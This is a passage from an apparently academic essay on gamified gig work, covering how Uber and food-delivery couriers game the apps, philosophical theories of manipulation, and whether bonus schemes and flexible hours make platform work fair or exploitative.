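When an order came in, couriers in Budapest saw only a code for the restaurant, and they learned the customer's address only after picking up the food. Ürmössy found that people who worked intensively learned the codes within two or three months. They also knew how far many restaurants delivered, so they could decline orders that might involve a long ride. After a delivery at the edge of a zone, couriers would delay pressing the button that confirmed it while they sprinted back towards the centre, hoping their next order would come from somewhere better.

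Playing these games takes shared knowledge, which drivers who never meet can pool online. Forum members compared ratings and earnings, tested theories about how the app assigned rides, and calculated whether Uber's status programme was worth the trouble. In one poll, more than 75% of respondents thought it was worthless. The poll is not representative, as Vasudevan and Chan point out, but it does show that many people who spent time discussing the game had little respect for it.

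### Whether gaming the app is resistance

Mason saw drivers in a Facebook group plan to log off together at 1:50 in the morning so that the sudden shortage would push fares up. She had never seen this work, though she cites researchers who say it occasionally does. A mass log-off is in effect a short strike, but Mason observes that it has done little to free anyone. Drawing on Burawoy, she explains that drivers direct their anger at the obstacles in the game, and that winning makes them more committed to playing.

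Vasudevan and Chan describe oppositional play as resistance, but they similarly conclude that the drivers ultimately consent to Uber's regime, because Uber still sets the conditions and can close the account of anyone who goes too far. Ürmössy separates games that stay within the company's limits, which she calls "making do", from those that go against its interests, which she calls "making out". In Burawoy's factory, however, making out suited the company well. She counts most of the Budapest couriers' games as making do, and even their bets with each other led to more deliveries.

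But some of the games cost the company money. In "longhauling", a driver takes a route that is longer than the one Uber suggests but takes no more time. The passenger has already agreed a price, so the driver's extra pay comes out of Uber's share. Drivers posted screenshots of trips on which Uber had lost money, sometimes with the negative figure circled. In Budapest, Archibald once falsely reported four flat tyres in a day to get out of deliveries up a hill. Woodcock and Johnson (2017), in *Gamification*, regard management's games as capturing play for the employer's purposes. Archibald's false reports fit an older radical tradition they describe, which used play to resist the regularity of everyday life.

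"Shuffling" is harder to defend because it harms passengers rather than Uber. The driver hides near the pickup point until five minutes have passed, then collects a $5 no-show fee from the waiting passenger. Drivers argued bitterly about it on the forum, and some said it was unfair to honest colleagues and put everyone at risk of discipline.

The view that gaming the app is a form of consent is hard to test, because if following the app's suggestions and cheating it both count as consent, hardly anything a driver does while logged on could count against the theory. Cameron's definition also requires workers to align their efforts with managerial interests, and a driver who takes a detour at Uber's expense is not doing that. She could reply that the company needs drivers on the road more than it needs obedient ones, and that someone who enjoys outwitting Uber for eight hours has still driven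 for eight hours. This reply works well for the airport driver, whose refusals ended in a completed trip, but less well for Archibald's punctures, which left the dispatcher to find another courier.

Specifying what the worker is supposed to be consenting to resolves much of the disagreement. The driver outside the dormitories accepted the job but fought over the fare, much as a person haggling at a market stall is willing to trade but does not accept the first price. He resisted on a point that matters a great deal to him, without threatening Uber's control of the system. Longhauling goes beyond haggling because the driver accepts the trip and then changes the bargain without telling the company.

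In *Expanding the Locus of Resistance*, Cameron and Hatim Rahman compared workers on two of the largest platforms and found that they had the most room to resist early in the labour process and less at each later stage. A driver can decline a request fairly easily, but she has little defence against a bad rating after the passenger has gone.

Platforms can also respond to collective action with another game. In November 2021 an open letter in the Budapest couriers' Facebook group called for a one-day boycott. Archibald told Ürmössy that if 300 people stopped work, Foodpanda could offer a small hourly bonus or announce a Panda challenge, and even riders who had planned to stay home would go to work. He was speculating, but he had just worked fourteen hours for such a bonus.

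### Who was there to be interviewed

Drivers who dislike the work can quit, and many do. Cameron cites estimates that 40% to 70% of drivers leave each year and that most last less than six months. Mason cites a report that only 4% remained after a year. The drivers in Cameron's sample had, on average, worked for fourteen months and completed 1,800 trips by their first interview. She acknowledges that how she recruited drivers kept turnover in the sample fairly low.

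She met roughly half of them by hailing rides, which favours those who drive most. Suppose half the drivers in a city work 40 hours a week and the other half work ten. A researcher who hails cars at random times will meet someone from the first group about four times in five:

40 / (40 + 10) = 80%

She reports that most app workers she talks to enjoy the job or prefer it to their alternatives, but this finding applies best to people who have stayed and who drive a lot. Their opinion is important because the platforms depend on them. But she was unlikely to talk to anyone who had tried the games for a month and found them insulting.

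The forum study has a different bias. Vasudevan and Chan chose threads with at least 50 comments about the new app or its promotions, and long threads tend to form around grievances and clever tricks. A driver who just completes the occasional quest has no reason to post. Vasudevan and Chan say they did not look at how many drivers grind and how many play against the app. Ürmössy did her Budapest interviews in winter, when couriers were scarce and shifts were easy to get. Her interviewees said the ranking mattered far more in summer.

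None of these researchers had a comparison group of similar workers who earned the same pay without the points, levels and progress bars, so they cannot say how much of the effort the games produced. Otto might have ridden just as long in the rain for a plain wage of the same amount. Interviews and fieldwork are good for learning what workers think they are doing and what tricks they use, such as Mason's sweets, which a payroll record would have missed.

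### Whether platforms still produce consent

Several recent writers doubt that platforms win the kind of consent Burawoy described. Minotakis argued at a 2026 conference that algorithmic management is not "consent-driven" in Burawoy's sense, because it relies on closer surveillance and opaque decisions and makes work more intense. Delivery riders still play games to some extent, looking for the best spot near a popular restaurant and trying out different rates of accepting and declining orders. But unlike Burawoy's operators, they have to guess at the rules. Sudden changes in pay add to their frustration, especially when they are already in conflict with management. Minotakis concludes that consent under these conditions is precarious and shades into coercion.

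His paper relies on other people's fieldwork. In its most speculative argument, he suggests that people who use a watch to rate their sleep and exercise get used to treating algorithms as experts, and so accept algorithmic judgements at work too. This is possible, but none of the ethnographies of drivers and couriers tests it. *Melting consent* (2025) also aims to revise Burawoy's analysis for food delivery, arguing that it belongs to an earlier era of monopoly capitalism.

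Fieldwork from 2018 gives the sceptics some support. For *Odds stacked against workers*, van Doorn and Chen (2021) interviewed 33 food couriers in New York and 46 in Beijing. In both cities, work and pay were plentiful at first and then got worse. Companies under pressure from investors to grow and cut costs experimented with game-like payment schemes, which made the reductions harder to see. The schemes differed between the cities, and van Doorn and Chen called them "Deal or No Deal" in New York and "Grab-and-Stack" in Beijing. Couriers in both cities were increasingly questioning the rules and their own commitment to playing.

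The walkout at Geer had a similar cause. Platform workers seem to tolerate much uncertainty about the next order, as Burawoy would expect, but they object when the company changes the reward for winning. Mason's bonuses, for example, shrank by more than half. Uber paid the top drivers in its status programme extra for one period and then stopped. Afterwards, forum members called the programme's points and badges a mind game.

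Platforms still seem to produce some consent, though. Drivers who buy water for strangers and check their ratings on days off are willingly putting effort into what management wants, without being threatened. Material need also plays a part. One Budapest courier said his alternative was working three shifts in a factory, and Archibald said that health care paid less than a quarter of what he was making. By Burawoy's own tests, need should account for much of the effort of workers who have no guaranteed pay or stable rules. A worker can need the money and enjoy the game at the same time, and interviews are a poor way to find out which of the two motivates her to work.

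Such consent can end quickly. One of the drivers Cameron followed was devoted to the relational game. He said he worked with the company, never for it, and called the arrangement a great partnership. Then the platform suspended him over a dubious complaint from a passenger. It reinstated him, but he told Cameron he "had finally realized what type of situation he was in", and he left soon afterwards. At Allied he could have taken his case through the grievance procedure, and if he had won, he might have thought better of the company.

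## What philosophers count as manipulation

A driver can enjoy a quest, earn good money from it and still wonder whether the app manipulated her into finishing it. Her enjoyment and earnings don't settle the question, because the answer depends on how the app got her to act. Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about which kinds of influence count.

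*The Ethics of Manipulation*, the philosopher Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised 2026), illustrates the difficulty of defining manipulation. In one example, Irving wants Tonya to change her plans but has run out of good arguments. He might exaggerate the advantages of his own idea, make her feel guilty, nag her or threaten to sulk. Most people would call each of these manipulation, though it is hard to see what exaggerating and sulking have in common. The word also can't cover every influence that is neither an argument nor a threat. An applicant who dresses up for a job interview is trying to impress, and his suit is little evidence of how he will work, but it would be odd to accuse him of manipulation.

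What manipulation is and when it is wrong are separate questions. The philosopher Allen Wood objects to defining manipulation as wrongful influence, much as murder is wrongful killing. He argues that moral argument should start from facts about a situation that give us reasons to condemn it. If "manipulative" only meant "wrongful", nobody could argue that a bonus scheme was wrong because it was manipulative, since they would have to show that it was wrong before they could call it manipulative.

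### Influence the target does not notice

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator covertly subverts a person's decision, usually by exploiting some weakness in how she thinks or feels, and doesn't have to say anything false. The definition fits a surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation and tells him it has a 90% survival rate. Some evidence suggests that fewer patients would agree if the surgeon said it had a 10% death rate. The patient hears the figure but doesn't notice that the way it was worded has swayed him.

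Uber's messages to drivers are one of their own examples. They think Uber exploited people's preoccupation with goals when it told the Tampa driver he was $10 short of $330. The driver could read the message and could probably guess that Uber wanted him to keep working, but he may not have noticed why an arbitrary round number made him want to. Whether Uber manipulated him therefore depends on what exactly he had to be unaware of.

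Sarah Mason, the Lyft driver who chased her rating, is a difficult case for this view. She had read Burawoy and understood how the rating influenced her, but she kept buying sweets for passengers. If awareness rules out manipulation, the same rating could manipulate a newcomer but not her. Susser and colleagues could reply that she understood the influence in general but wasn't thinking about it while driving. That reply doesn't work for nagging or guilt trips, which are hard for the target to miss. Some philosophers say instead that the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a teenager who nags for a new phone and is open about what he wants.

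Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, adds the moral worry that if victims can undo manipulation simply by becoming aware of it, people may focus on educating victims when they should be disciplining manipulators. A platform could then answer every complaint by giving workers information about goal-setting. That would be an unattractive result, but it doesn't prove the definition false.

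A designer might defend the message by saying that a screen has to display something, and whatever it displays will influence drivers. Defenders of nudges make a similar argument. (A nudge changes how choices are presented without removing options or greatly changing the incentives to choose them.) The encyclopedia gives the counterexample of a man on a packed subway train who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Passengers on the train cannot avoid bumping into each other, but that does not excuse what he did.

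### Tricks and pressure

An older view treats manipulation as a broad kind of trickery. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle 1996) describes it as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. In the standard example, Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello* tricks Othello into believing that his wife is unfaithful, and into jealousy that nothing she has done justifies.

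Because the trickery view includes attention, it can cover true messages. The $330 figure may have been accurate, but it gave the driver no information about whether another trip was worth taking. Anne Barnhill's 2014 version adds that the person falls short in ways that are typically not in her self-interest, or are probably not in her self-interest in the circumstances.

Trickery theorists disagree about whose ideals count. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* describes Noggle's 1996 standard as the ideals that the influencer endorses. Suppose a supervisor sincerely but wrongly believes that overtime leads to promotion, and tells a new clerk so. He believes he has given her a good reason to stay late, so on this view he has not manipulated her. Jason Hanna defends an objective standard, which risks counting the supervisor's honest mistake as manipulation. The influencer's standard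 has a different problem, since a company that believed its own propaganda could never manipulate anyone with it.

Neither standard covers nagging or emotional blackmail, in which Irving may have told Tonya only the truth. Such cases fit a view of manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion. In their 1986 work on medical consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs it, but he takes it because refusing would be awkward and he wants to stay on good terms with the doctor. Refusing would be difficult, but not overwhelmingly so.

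A temporary worker at River High Tech who wondered whether refusing a Saturday might count against her was in a similar position. Whether this was pressure or coercion depends on how bad her alternatives were. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver call it coercion when the incentive is so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist it.

Pressure isn't necessary for manipulation, because Iago can manipulate Othello by planting a handkerchief. It may not be sufficient either. A union that announces a strike puts pressure on an employer, and few people would call that manipulation. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that some manipulation takes this form. Joel Rudinow (1978) defined manipulation as influence through deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. His definition covers more cases than one based on deception or pressure alone, but it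 doesn't explain why such different tactics deserve the same name.

Another of Rudinow's examples shows that a manipulator can also work on someone's situation. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward fools a police officer into thinking he is suicidal. The psychiatrist sees through him, but her hospital's rules force her to admit him at the officer's request. The man gets his way with her by leaving her no other option, without deceiving her as he did the officer. If Domingo was right that the app withheld his ninety-sixth ride, Uber's treatment of him somewhat resembled both cases, because it changed his situation and may have left him with a false belief about his chances. The philosopher Claudia Mills, however, would reserve the word "manipulation" for tampering with what goes on in someone's mind.

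### Interfering with a person's reasons

Several recent accounts start from the idea that a manipulator interferes with someone's efforts to act on good reasons. Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". Massimo Renzo (2025) holds that a manipulator intentionally undermines a person's efforts to respond adequately to her reasons. As a result, she fails to do what she has reason to do, or does it for the wrong reason. Renzo thinks the manipulator needs her to keep reasoning, because his plan depends on the conclusion she will reach.

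These accounts handle emotion better than the cruder idea that manipulation is any influence that isn't rational. A gruesome picture of a smoker's lung, for example, can help a smoker give proper weight to a danger he already knew about. The accounts can also explain what might be wrong with a feature that involves neither a lie nor a penalty. Susser and colleagues note that Uber's app lines up the next request before the current ride has ended. A driver who would have stopped to think about how tired she was may never get the chance. If Uber queues rides to prevent that pause, Renzo would have grounds to call it manipulation. But queueing also cuts the time drivers spend waiting without pay, and a company that did it for that purpose would not be interfering with anyone's reasoning.

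Pressure causes difficulty here too. When Irving threatens to end the friendship, he gives Tonya a real reason to do what he wants, and she may respond to it well. The temporary worker who gives up her Saturday may likewise be weighing her reasons correctly. Another difficulty is deciding which reasons count. A driver with rent due on Monday has a financial reason to keep going and a safety reason to stop. An app that emphasises the rent may help her act on the financial reason and stop her from acting on the safety one. We can't use a theory to judge whether the app has manipulated her unless the theory specifies which reasons matter.

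### Getting someone to make a mistake

Noggle has since tried to say what tricks and pressure have in common. *Manipulation* (2025) defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into someone's mental states or processes. A trick produces a faulty belief or emotion. Pressure, on this account, is manipulative when it gets someone to act against her own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. Tonya, for example, may still think she ought to refuse Irving but give in for the sake of a quiet evening. One of the tendencies Noggle says manipulators exploit is our habit of choosing a lesser good because it is available immediately.

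Suppose a driver has decided to stop work at ten, but every time she tries to log off, the app asks whether she is sure. At the fourth prompt she takes another trip, though she still thinks she should go home. She has made a mistake by her own standards because the prompts wore her down. Nagging seems to work this way whether it comes from software or a person.

It describes the temporary worker less well. If volunteering on Saturday was the sensible way to keep her job, she made no mistake, and on Noggle's account the firm did not manipulate her. Noggle could say that the firm made a veiled threat, which is bad even if it isn't manipulation. The patient with the touchy doctor is a harder case for Noggle. He may have reasonably judged that a good relationship was worth taking a pill for. Faden, Beauchamp and King would still say that the doctor manipulated him. Shlomo Cohen, another philosopher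 who has written a book on manipulation, also questions whether akrasia can explain manipulative pressure.

### Influence chosen only because it works

Klenk focuses on the manipulator's choice of method and largely ignores what happens in the victim's mind. On his "indifference view", a manipulator wants to influence someone effectively but doesn't choose his method in order to reveal reasons to that person. One of Klenk's examples is a politician who puts a picture of foreign-looking people in an advertisement because it will stir up racial hatred. The politician doesn't care whether the picture gives anyone a reason to vote for him.

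The view does not require a wish to hurt anybody, so it suits markets, where companies pursue their own interests and may not think about the harm at all. Suppose Uber's staff tested two log-off messages and chose the one that kept more drivers on the road. On this view, if the staff never considered whether the message helped drivers to decide, they manipulated the drivers, even if some were glad of the extra trip. An investigator could find this out from the company's records of how it chose the message. To apply the mistake account, she would need to know what each driver was thinking.

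Klenk judges whether an explanation is manipulative by why someone chose to explain things that way, and accepts some surprising consequences. Someone who picks an explanation of a pay formula purely for its effect manipulates people even if the explanation happens to be clear, while someone who honestly tries to explain the formula and only confuses them does not. Similarly, a company might publish its formula for the best of reasons but still manipulate users if it chooses to do so by video only to win their favour. It isn't manipulating them if it chooses video because it thinks videos help people understand.

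Klenk's definition may be too broad. The applicant in his interview suit is trying to be effective, and he probably isn't trying to reveal reasons. Ordinary bonuses raise the same problem, since employers offer them mostly because they work. A defender could correctly reply that a clearly stated bonus reveals the reason it creates. But Klenk's test is about the employer's motive, so a fair and well-explained bonus could still count as manipulation.

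### Whether a definition is necessary

Because proposed definitions of manipulation face so many counterexamples, some philosophers doubt that it can be defined by necessary and sufficient conditions. Cohen (2025), in *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*, argues that cases of manipulation resemble clear examples of it to varying degrees, and that the metaphor of operating a person as if she were a machine unites them. How well the metaphor fits depends on features that include the intention behind the influence, whether it works on the target's mind or exploits her vulnerabilities, how open it is, how unwelcome its effects are and how far it departs from what people expect in that situation. No set of these features is both necessary and sufficient, so on this view manipulation has no sharp boundary.

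In the chapter *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, Cohen adds that rational persuasion and other kinds of influence are often inseparable. A bonus quest, for example, gives a driver a financial reason to work and a progress bar that makes her want to finish, and she would struggle to say how much of her evening's effort was due to each. On Cohen's account, small changes can also make a practice more or less manipulative. A log-off message becomes more manipulative if the company aims it at drivers it knows are behind with their rent, and less so if it explains where the figure comes from.

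The drawback of this flexibility is that Cohen counts many harmless things as manipulation. One example is using a non-rational influence to calm someone's insecurities and make a conversation easier. By this standard, a supervisor who jokes with a nervous new courier is manipulating her slightly. Most people who complain of manipulation mean something worse, so they would learn little from being told that a quest is manipulative in the same broad sense as a friendly joke.

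Barnhill now recommends a more practical approach. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), summarise her chapter as saying that people who call an influence manipulative should work out what troubles them about it, then ask whether that kind of influence is really a problem. The Tampa message could prompt two complaints. It appeared just when the driver had decided to stop, and it made a goal out of a number that had nothing to do with whether the next trip was worthwhile. A company could address the second complaint by replacing the number with expected hourly earnings. People who disagree about the word "manipulation" could still agree that this would be an improvement.

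Her advice is useful for criticising an app. But medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation can invalidate a patient's consent, and anyone who wants to say the same about a worker's consent still needs to know which influences count as manipulation. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks an approximate definition is enough for legal purposes if it identifies the forms of manipulation that deserve regulation.

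### When and why manipulation is wrong

Few philosophers think that manipulation is wrong in all circumstances. If Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city, her interrogator, Irving, may surely play on her feelings to find it. On one view, doing so is still wrong to some degree, but saving lives outweighs the wrong, and he ought to use an honest method if an equally good one is available. On another view, manipulation is only presumed to be wrong, and the presumption disappears in a case like this. Marcia Baron combines the two views. She thinks that some manipulation, perhaps a feint in sport, is not wrong at all, while the rest is wrong to a degree that other considerations can outweigh. Noggle holds that manipulation is always presumptively immoral, though extreme situations can justify it. Cohen thinks it is often bad but not inherently so.

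Harm cannot fully explain why manipulation is wrong. Suppose a dispatcher sees that a courier is too tired to ride safely and falsely tells her that there are no more orders. She goes home and is better off. He may have been right to lie if she would not listen, but it would have been better to tell her the truth first. This suggests that the lie wronged her somewhat even though it helped her. If so, a platform cannot clear itself of manipulation merely by showing that its messages raised drivers' earnings. Any harm that manipulation does cause still makes the wrong worse.

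Many writers say that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy, a person's ability to govern her own life. But manipulation can sometimes protect autonomy. For example, Irving might use a trick to keep Tonya from going back to an abusive partner she had decided for herself to leave. Sarah Buss objects more generally that a manipulator normally leaves the choice to the victim, and that an autonomous person would not reject all manipulation, since courtship involves a good deal of it. The obvious reply is that someone who chooses on false information is less able to achieve her own aims, even if the choice felt free.

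Another explanation is that manipulators treat people as things. Mills writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons as "causal levers", and a bad reason can move someone as well as a good one. Renzo thinks the manipulator uses the victim's ability to reason as a means to the manipulator's ends. He thinks this is true even when the manipulation is for the victim's own good, because the manipulator still imposes a plan on someone entitled to make her own. In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, Cohen denies that treating people as machines in this sense must be disrespectful. His example of a joking supervisor supports him, but Renzo's description better fits a company that tests messages on thousands of drivers to see which keeps them on the road longest.

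*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives a reason against manipulation that does not depend on respect. Manipulators substitute their own choices for those of the people affected, who are likely to know more about their own situation. Platforms complicate this argument because they often know more than a driver about where her next fare will come from, although she knows more about her tiredness, her rent and who is waiting for her at home. A message that told her what the platform knew and left the decision to her would use both kinds of knowledge.

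Patricia Greenspan thinks that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of the relationship between the manipulator and the person manipulated. On this view, a worker might tolerate sales talk from a shop that she would resent from her manager. Sophie Gibert goes further and argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. If that is correct, critics of platforms would do better to say which right a quest violates. Gibert's opponents ask whether every clear case of wrongful manipulation infringes such a right, and whether she has independent grounds for believing that the right exists.

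People can also be too quick to see manipulation. Sarah Skwire accused two economists who wrote about manipulative marketing of contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves. Her warning applies to writers on gig work. Couriers in Budapest who cycled for fourteen hours to make fifty deliveries earned well by local standards. A professor might think that nobody in his right mind would do this, but the choice looks strange mainly to people who do not need the money.

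### Games at work

Manipulation is one of several things that can go wrong when a company turns work into a game. Kim and Werbach (2016), in *More than Just a Game*, reject the view that gamification is always exploitative and distinguish four possible objections to it. Two concern the relationship between the company and the players. The company exploits players if it takes unfair advantage of them in the real world, and it manipulates them if the game leads them to make choices that serve the company and are not autonomous. The other two concern the players as individuals and apply whether or not the company gains. A game can harm people in the real world or damage their character while they play.

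Kim and Werbach's main example of harm comes from Disneyland's hotels in Anaheim, California, where a large screen ranked housekeeping staff by performance. The workers called it "the electronic whip". Some skipped bathroom breaks, and others panicked about losing their jobs. None of this required deception, and Kim and Werbach point out that more information about the ranking would only have increased the humiliation. To illustrate the concern about character, they imagine two men who compete to save a drowning child for points. The men do the right thing, but the game encourages them to care more about the score than the child.

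The four categories overlap more than the scheme suggests. The hotel ranking, for example, was harmful partly because of the company's power over the staff, which is a fact about their relationship. The scheme is still useful because a game may pass one test and fail another, as when a company discloses everything about a leaderboard but makes its workers miserable with it.

Kim and Werbach think a company manipulates workers if it conceals a game's purpose because it knows they would otherwise not take part. They also worry about games that stop people from reflecting, whether through compulsion or mere distraction. Their rule of thumb is that if a player would conclude, on rational reflection, that she could have spent the time better, there is good initial reason to think the company has manipulated her. That reflection has to be based on what she knew when she chose to play. A courier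 who knowingly takes a 60% chance of a bonus and misses it may wish she had gone home, but she has lost a fair bet.

Kim and Werbach ask whether workers can consent to deception for fun, as poker players consent to bluffing. They say the answer is unclear, because a game at work falls under the norms of both play and employment, and they quote the maxim "whoever must play, cannot play". If a job requires the game and the only way out is to quit, a worker's agreement may mean little. Some game techniques may also override reflection, so that even a well-informed worker's agreement is doubtful evidence of consent. Some things are unacceptable even with consent. Letting workers change the look of the game, which two researchers suggested might represent consent, seems a very weak form of it.

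Such consent could be valid in some cases. A call centre might train its staff with a detective game after telling them that some clues would be false, and let anyone do ordinary training instead at the same pay. The staff would have agreed to a puzzle, and nothing they cared about outside it would depend on the lies. A quest is different because the prize is part of a driver's income. A poker player also knows that bluffing is allowed and may bluff in return, whereas a driver who accepts a quest has agreed to a target and a payment. It would be a stretch to infer that she also agreed to let the company mislead her about her chances. By the same reasoning, Foodpanda had not agreed to Archibald's invented punctures.

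### What each account would ask about the courier

The courier who is six deliveries short of her bonus sees an accurate count of the deliveries she has left, but not the platform's forecast. On any of the accounts, we would need more facts to decide whether the platform is manipulating her.

| Account | What it would need to know about the message |
|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Whether she notices, or could easily notice, how the count of remaining deliveries affects her decision |
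| Trickery (early Noggle, Barnhill) | Whether the message makes her overrate her chances or attend too much to the count, and whether its designers saw that as a fault |
| Pressure (Faden, Beauchamp and King) | Whether stopping costs her anything beyond the bonus, such as priority for later work |
| Interference with reasons (Gorin, Renzo) | Whether the platform left out the forecast in order to stop her from weighing her chances properly |
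| Induced mistake (Noggle) | Whether the message caused her misjudgement or got her to ride on against her better judgement |
| Indifference (Klenk) | Why the platform chose this message, and whether helping her decide had any part in the choice |
| No sharp boundary (Cohen) | How strongly features such as concealment and the use of her vulnerabilities are present |

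## Whether accepting an incentive makes it fair

Suppose the courier's platform had hidden nothing. The app tells her she has a 40% chance of finishing the quest, and she stays anyway because her rent is due and she can't pass up a chance at €60. Under most accounts of manipulation, there would be little wrong with that message. Some people would add that she accepted a fair offer, while others would say the company took advantage of someone who could not afford to go home.

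### The fair-offer view

A bonus gives a worker one more option. If she turns it down, she keeps her base pay and whatever else she had before. If she accepts, she presumably expects to be better off. Extra pay for a busy Friday evening is also a good reason to work then, so the company is appealing to her judgement. Anyone who wants to ban the bonus has to explain why they can judge the value of her evening better than she can.

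Defenders of this view can also point to what workers gain from choosing their hours. Chen, Chevalier and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Flexible Work*, estimated this gain from hourly records of nearly 200,000 Uber drivers in the United States between September 2015 and April 2016. Their method relies on the reservation wage, the lowest hourly pay at which a person would work. If a driver works in an hour when she can expect $15 but stays at home in another when she could expect $25, her reservation wage is probably higher in the second hour. The economists used many such choices to estimate how each driver's reservation wage varied over the week and how often it changed unexpectedly.

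A driver's gain from an hour's work, which economists call her surplus, is her expected pay minus her reservation wage. Take a driver who expects $20 an hour on both Tuesday and Thursday evenings. On Tuesday her sister can look after her son, so she would drive for $12. On Thursday nobody can, and she would want $35. If she chooses her own hours, she drives on Tuesday and gains $8 an hour. A job that required both evenings would bring her

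(20 − 12) + (20 − 35) = −$7

for each pair of hours, and she would turn it down.

Chen and colleagues found that drivers' surplus was more than twice what it would have been under less flexible arrangements, and that drivers would work less than a third as much if the same pay came with inflexible hours. One of the economists worked for Uber and another had worked there and still held stock options, though the company had no right to dispute their conclusions. A bigger limitation is that everyone in the data had already chosen to drive for Uber, so they probably cared more about flexibility than most people. The paper contrasts them with applicants for call-centre jobs, who on average would give up little pay for flexible hours, although they strongly disliked letting an employer set their schedules at its discretion.

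Later research supports the general finding more than the exact figure. In *Reservation Wages and Workers' Valuation of Job Flexibility*, Chen, Ding and colleagues used a large field experiment at Uber to estimate the same quantities. They show that observational pay data, which the earlier study used, gives biased estimates of reservation wages. Oberholzer-Gee (2021) studied food-delivery drivers and found that the vast majority valued flexibility significantly.

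Fisher (2024), in *Worker Welfare in the Gig Economy*, asked more broadly how much people who deliver food by motorcycle in the UK gain over whatever else they would do with their time. He had an insurer's records of their hours from 2019 to 2021, but not their pay. Couriers have to buy special insurance, either by the hour or for 30 days, so their choice of policy indicates how much they expect to work. A quarter of them picked the policy that turned out to cost more. Those who bought a 30-day policy but worked too little to justify it tended to reduce their hours and leave sooner. Fisher takes this as a sign that they had overrated the job and were realizing it. The value such a courier put on the job just before and just after deciding to leave gives a range for the value of her best alternative.

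By this method, the average courier gained £1,066 a month, about a third of what the average UK employee earns. But mistaken expectations left one courier in six worse off than without the job, which seriously weakens the idea that workers who accept an offer must benefit from it. Mistaken expectations also kept out people who would have gained, and Fisher estimates that the total surplus would be 21% higher without these mistakes.

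Online freelancers seem to do well too. In *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms*, Stanton and Thomas (2025) find that freelancers keep a significant share of the gains from trade, because clients have trouble searching and workers differ enough not to compete directly. Stanton and Thomas also calculate that traditional employment rules would reduce hiring on these platforms and make everyone in the market, including workers, worse off.

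### What a large gain leaves out

A worker's surplus depends on her alternatives as well as her job. Suppose two couriers each earn €15 an hour. One could earn €13 in a bakery, so she gains €2 an hour by riding. The other has no other job within reach and would ride for €5, so he gains €10. He gains five times as much only because his alternatives are worse. If the bakery closed, her surplus would rise too, although the platform had done nothing for her.

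Fisher suggests that poor alternatives may help explain the large surplus he found. Most gig workers are in the bottom half of the income distribution, and many start after losing income, when extra money matters most to them. Workers value flexibility for a similar reason. Chen and colleagues cite a Federal Reserve finding that 47% of American households would have difficulty covering an unexpected $400 expense. Someone in that position benefits greatly from a job she can start the same afternoon, and she is also unlikely to be choosy about the terms.

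A second problem with using this evidence to show that bonuses are fair is that the studies measure the value of choosing when to work and when to stop, and a quest makes stopping expensive. If Domingo had gone home to a sick child after 95 of his 96 trips, he would have lost $100. The research on flexibility supports letting drivers log off whenever they like more than it supports quests.

A defender can answer that drivers who want full flexibility are free to ignore the quests. Whether that costs them anything depends on what the base pay would have been without the bonus. Suppose a platform pays €12 an hour, and a courier who rides 30 hours a week earns €360. The company then cuts the rate to €10 and introduces a weekly quest worth €60. A courier who completes it earns

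(30 × 10) + 60 = €360

as before, while one who ignores it earns €300. On the screen this looks like an extra option, but the courier used to be able to earn €360 without meeting any target, and now she can't.

Motorcycle-taxi drivers for the Indonesian company Go-Jek were in a more extreme position. In *Black Box or Hidden Abode?*, Moore and Joyce (2020) cite 2017 research on drivers whose basic rates were as low as 7 to 14 US cents a kilometre. These rates did not cover their daily living expenses, so they relied on a bonus that the company paid only to drivers who met its minimum requirements. Drivers were free to forgo the bonus only in the sense that nobody would stop them.

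### Unfair advantage without a trick

Daniel Susser, one of the philosophers who define manipulation as hidden influence, thinks a company can also wrong workers without manipulating them. In *Exploitation in the Platform Age*, he defines wrongful exploitation as taking advantage of someone in an unfair or degrading way. He holds that an exchange can be voluntary, benefit both sides and still be wrong. His argument does not rely on Marx's theory of value, so readers who reject Burawoy's argument can still accept his.

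An agreement may be unfair because of how the parties reached it, for instance if one deceived the other, or because of its terms. A sweatshop owner can be completely honest about wages and conditions, and workers with few alternatives can understand them and accept. Both sides gain. Susser thinks the arrangement is still unfair if the owner keeps more than his fair share of what they produce together and could afford to pay more.

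Unfair division of the gains can't explain every case of exploitation. A traveller offers a hiker dying of thirst in the desert a bottle of water for $1,000. The hiker values his life at far more than $1,000, so he gets most of the gain from the sale, but the seller still seems to have exploited him. Susser draws on Allen Wood, who thinks it is degrading for someone to use your weakness for their own ends. The example matters for the economists' findings because it shows that a person can gain enormously from an exchange and still have a complaint about how the other side treated him.

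Susser argues that gig platforms often exploit workers who lack other jobs and depend on the income. The platforms charge high fees and make drivers cover costs that companies normally pay, such as insurance and maintenance. He accepts that the accusation may be unwarranted for drivers who are only earning a little extra on the side. He also thinks that Uber created some of the dependence it benefits from, by using investors' money to undercut its competitors and drive them out of business. This is a fair point about former taxi drivers, but it is less convincing for someone who compared driving with a job at Walmart, because Uber did not take that alternative away.

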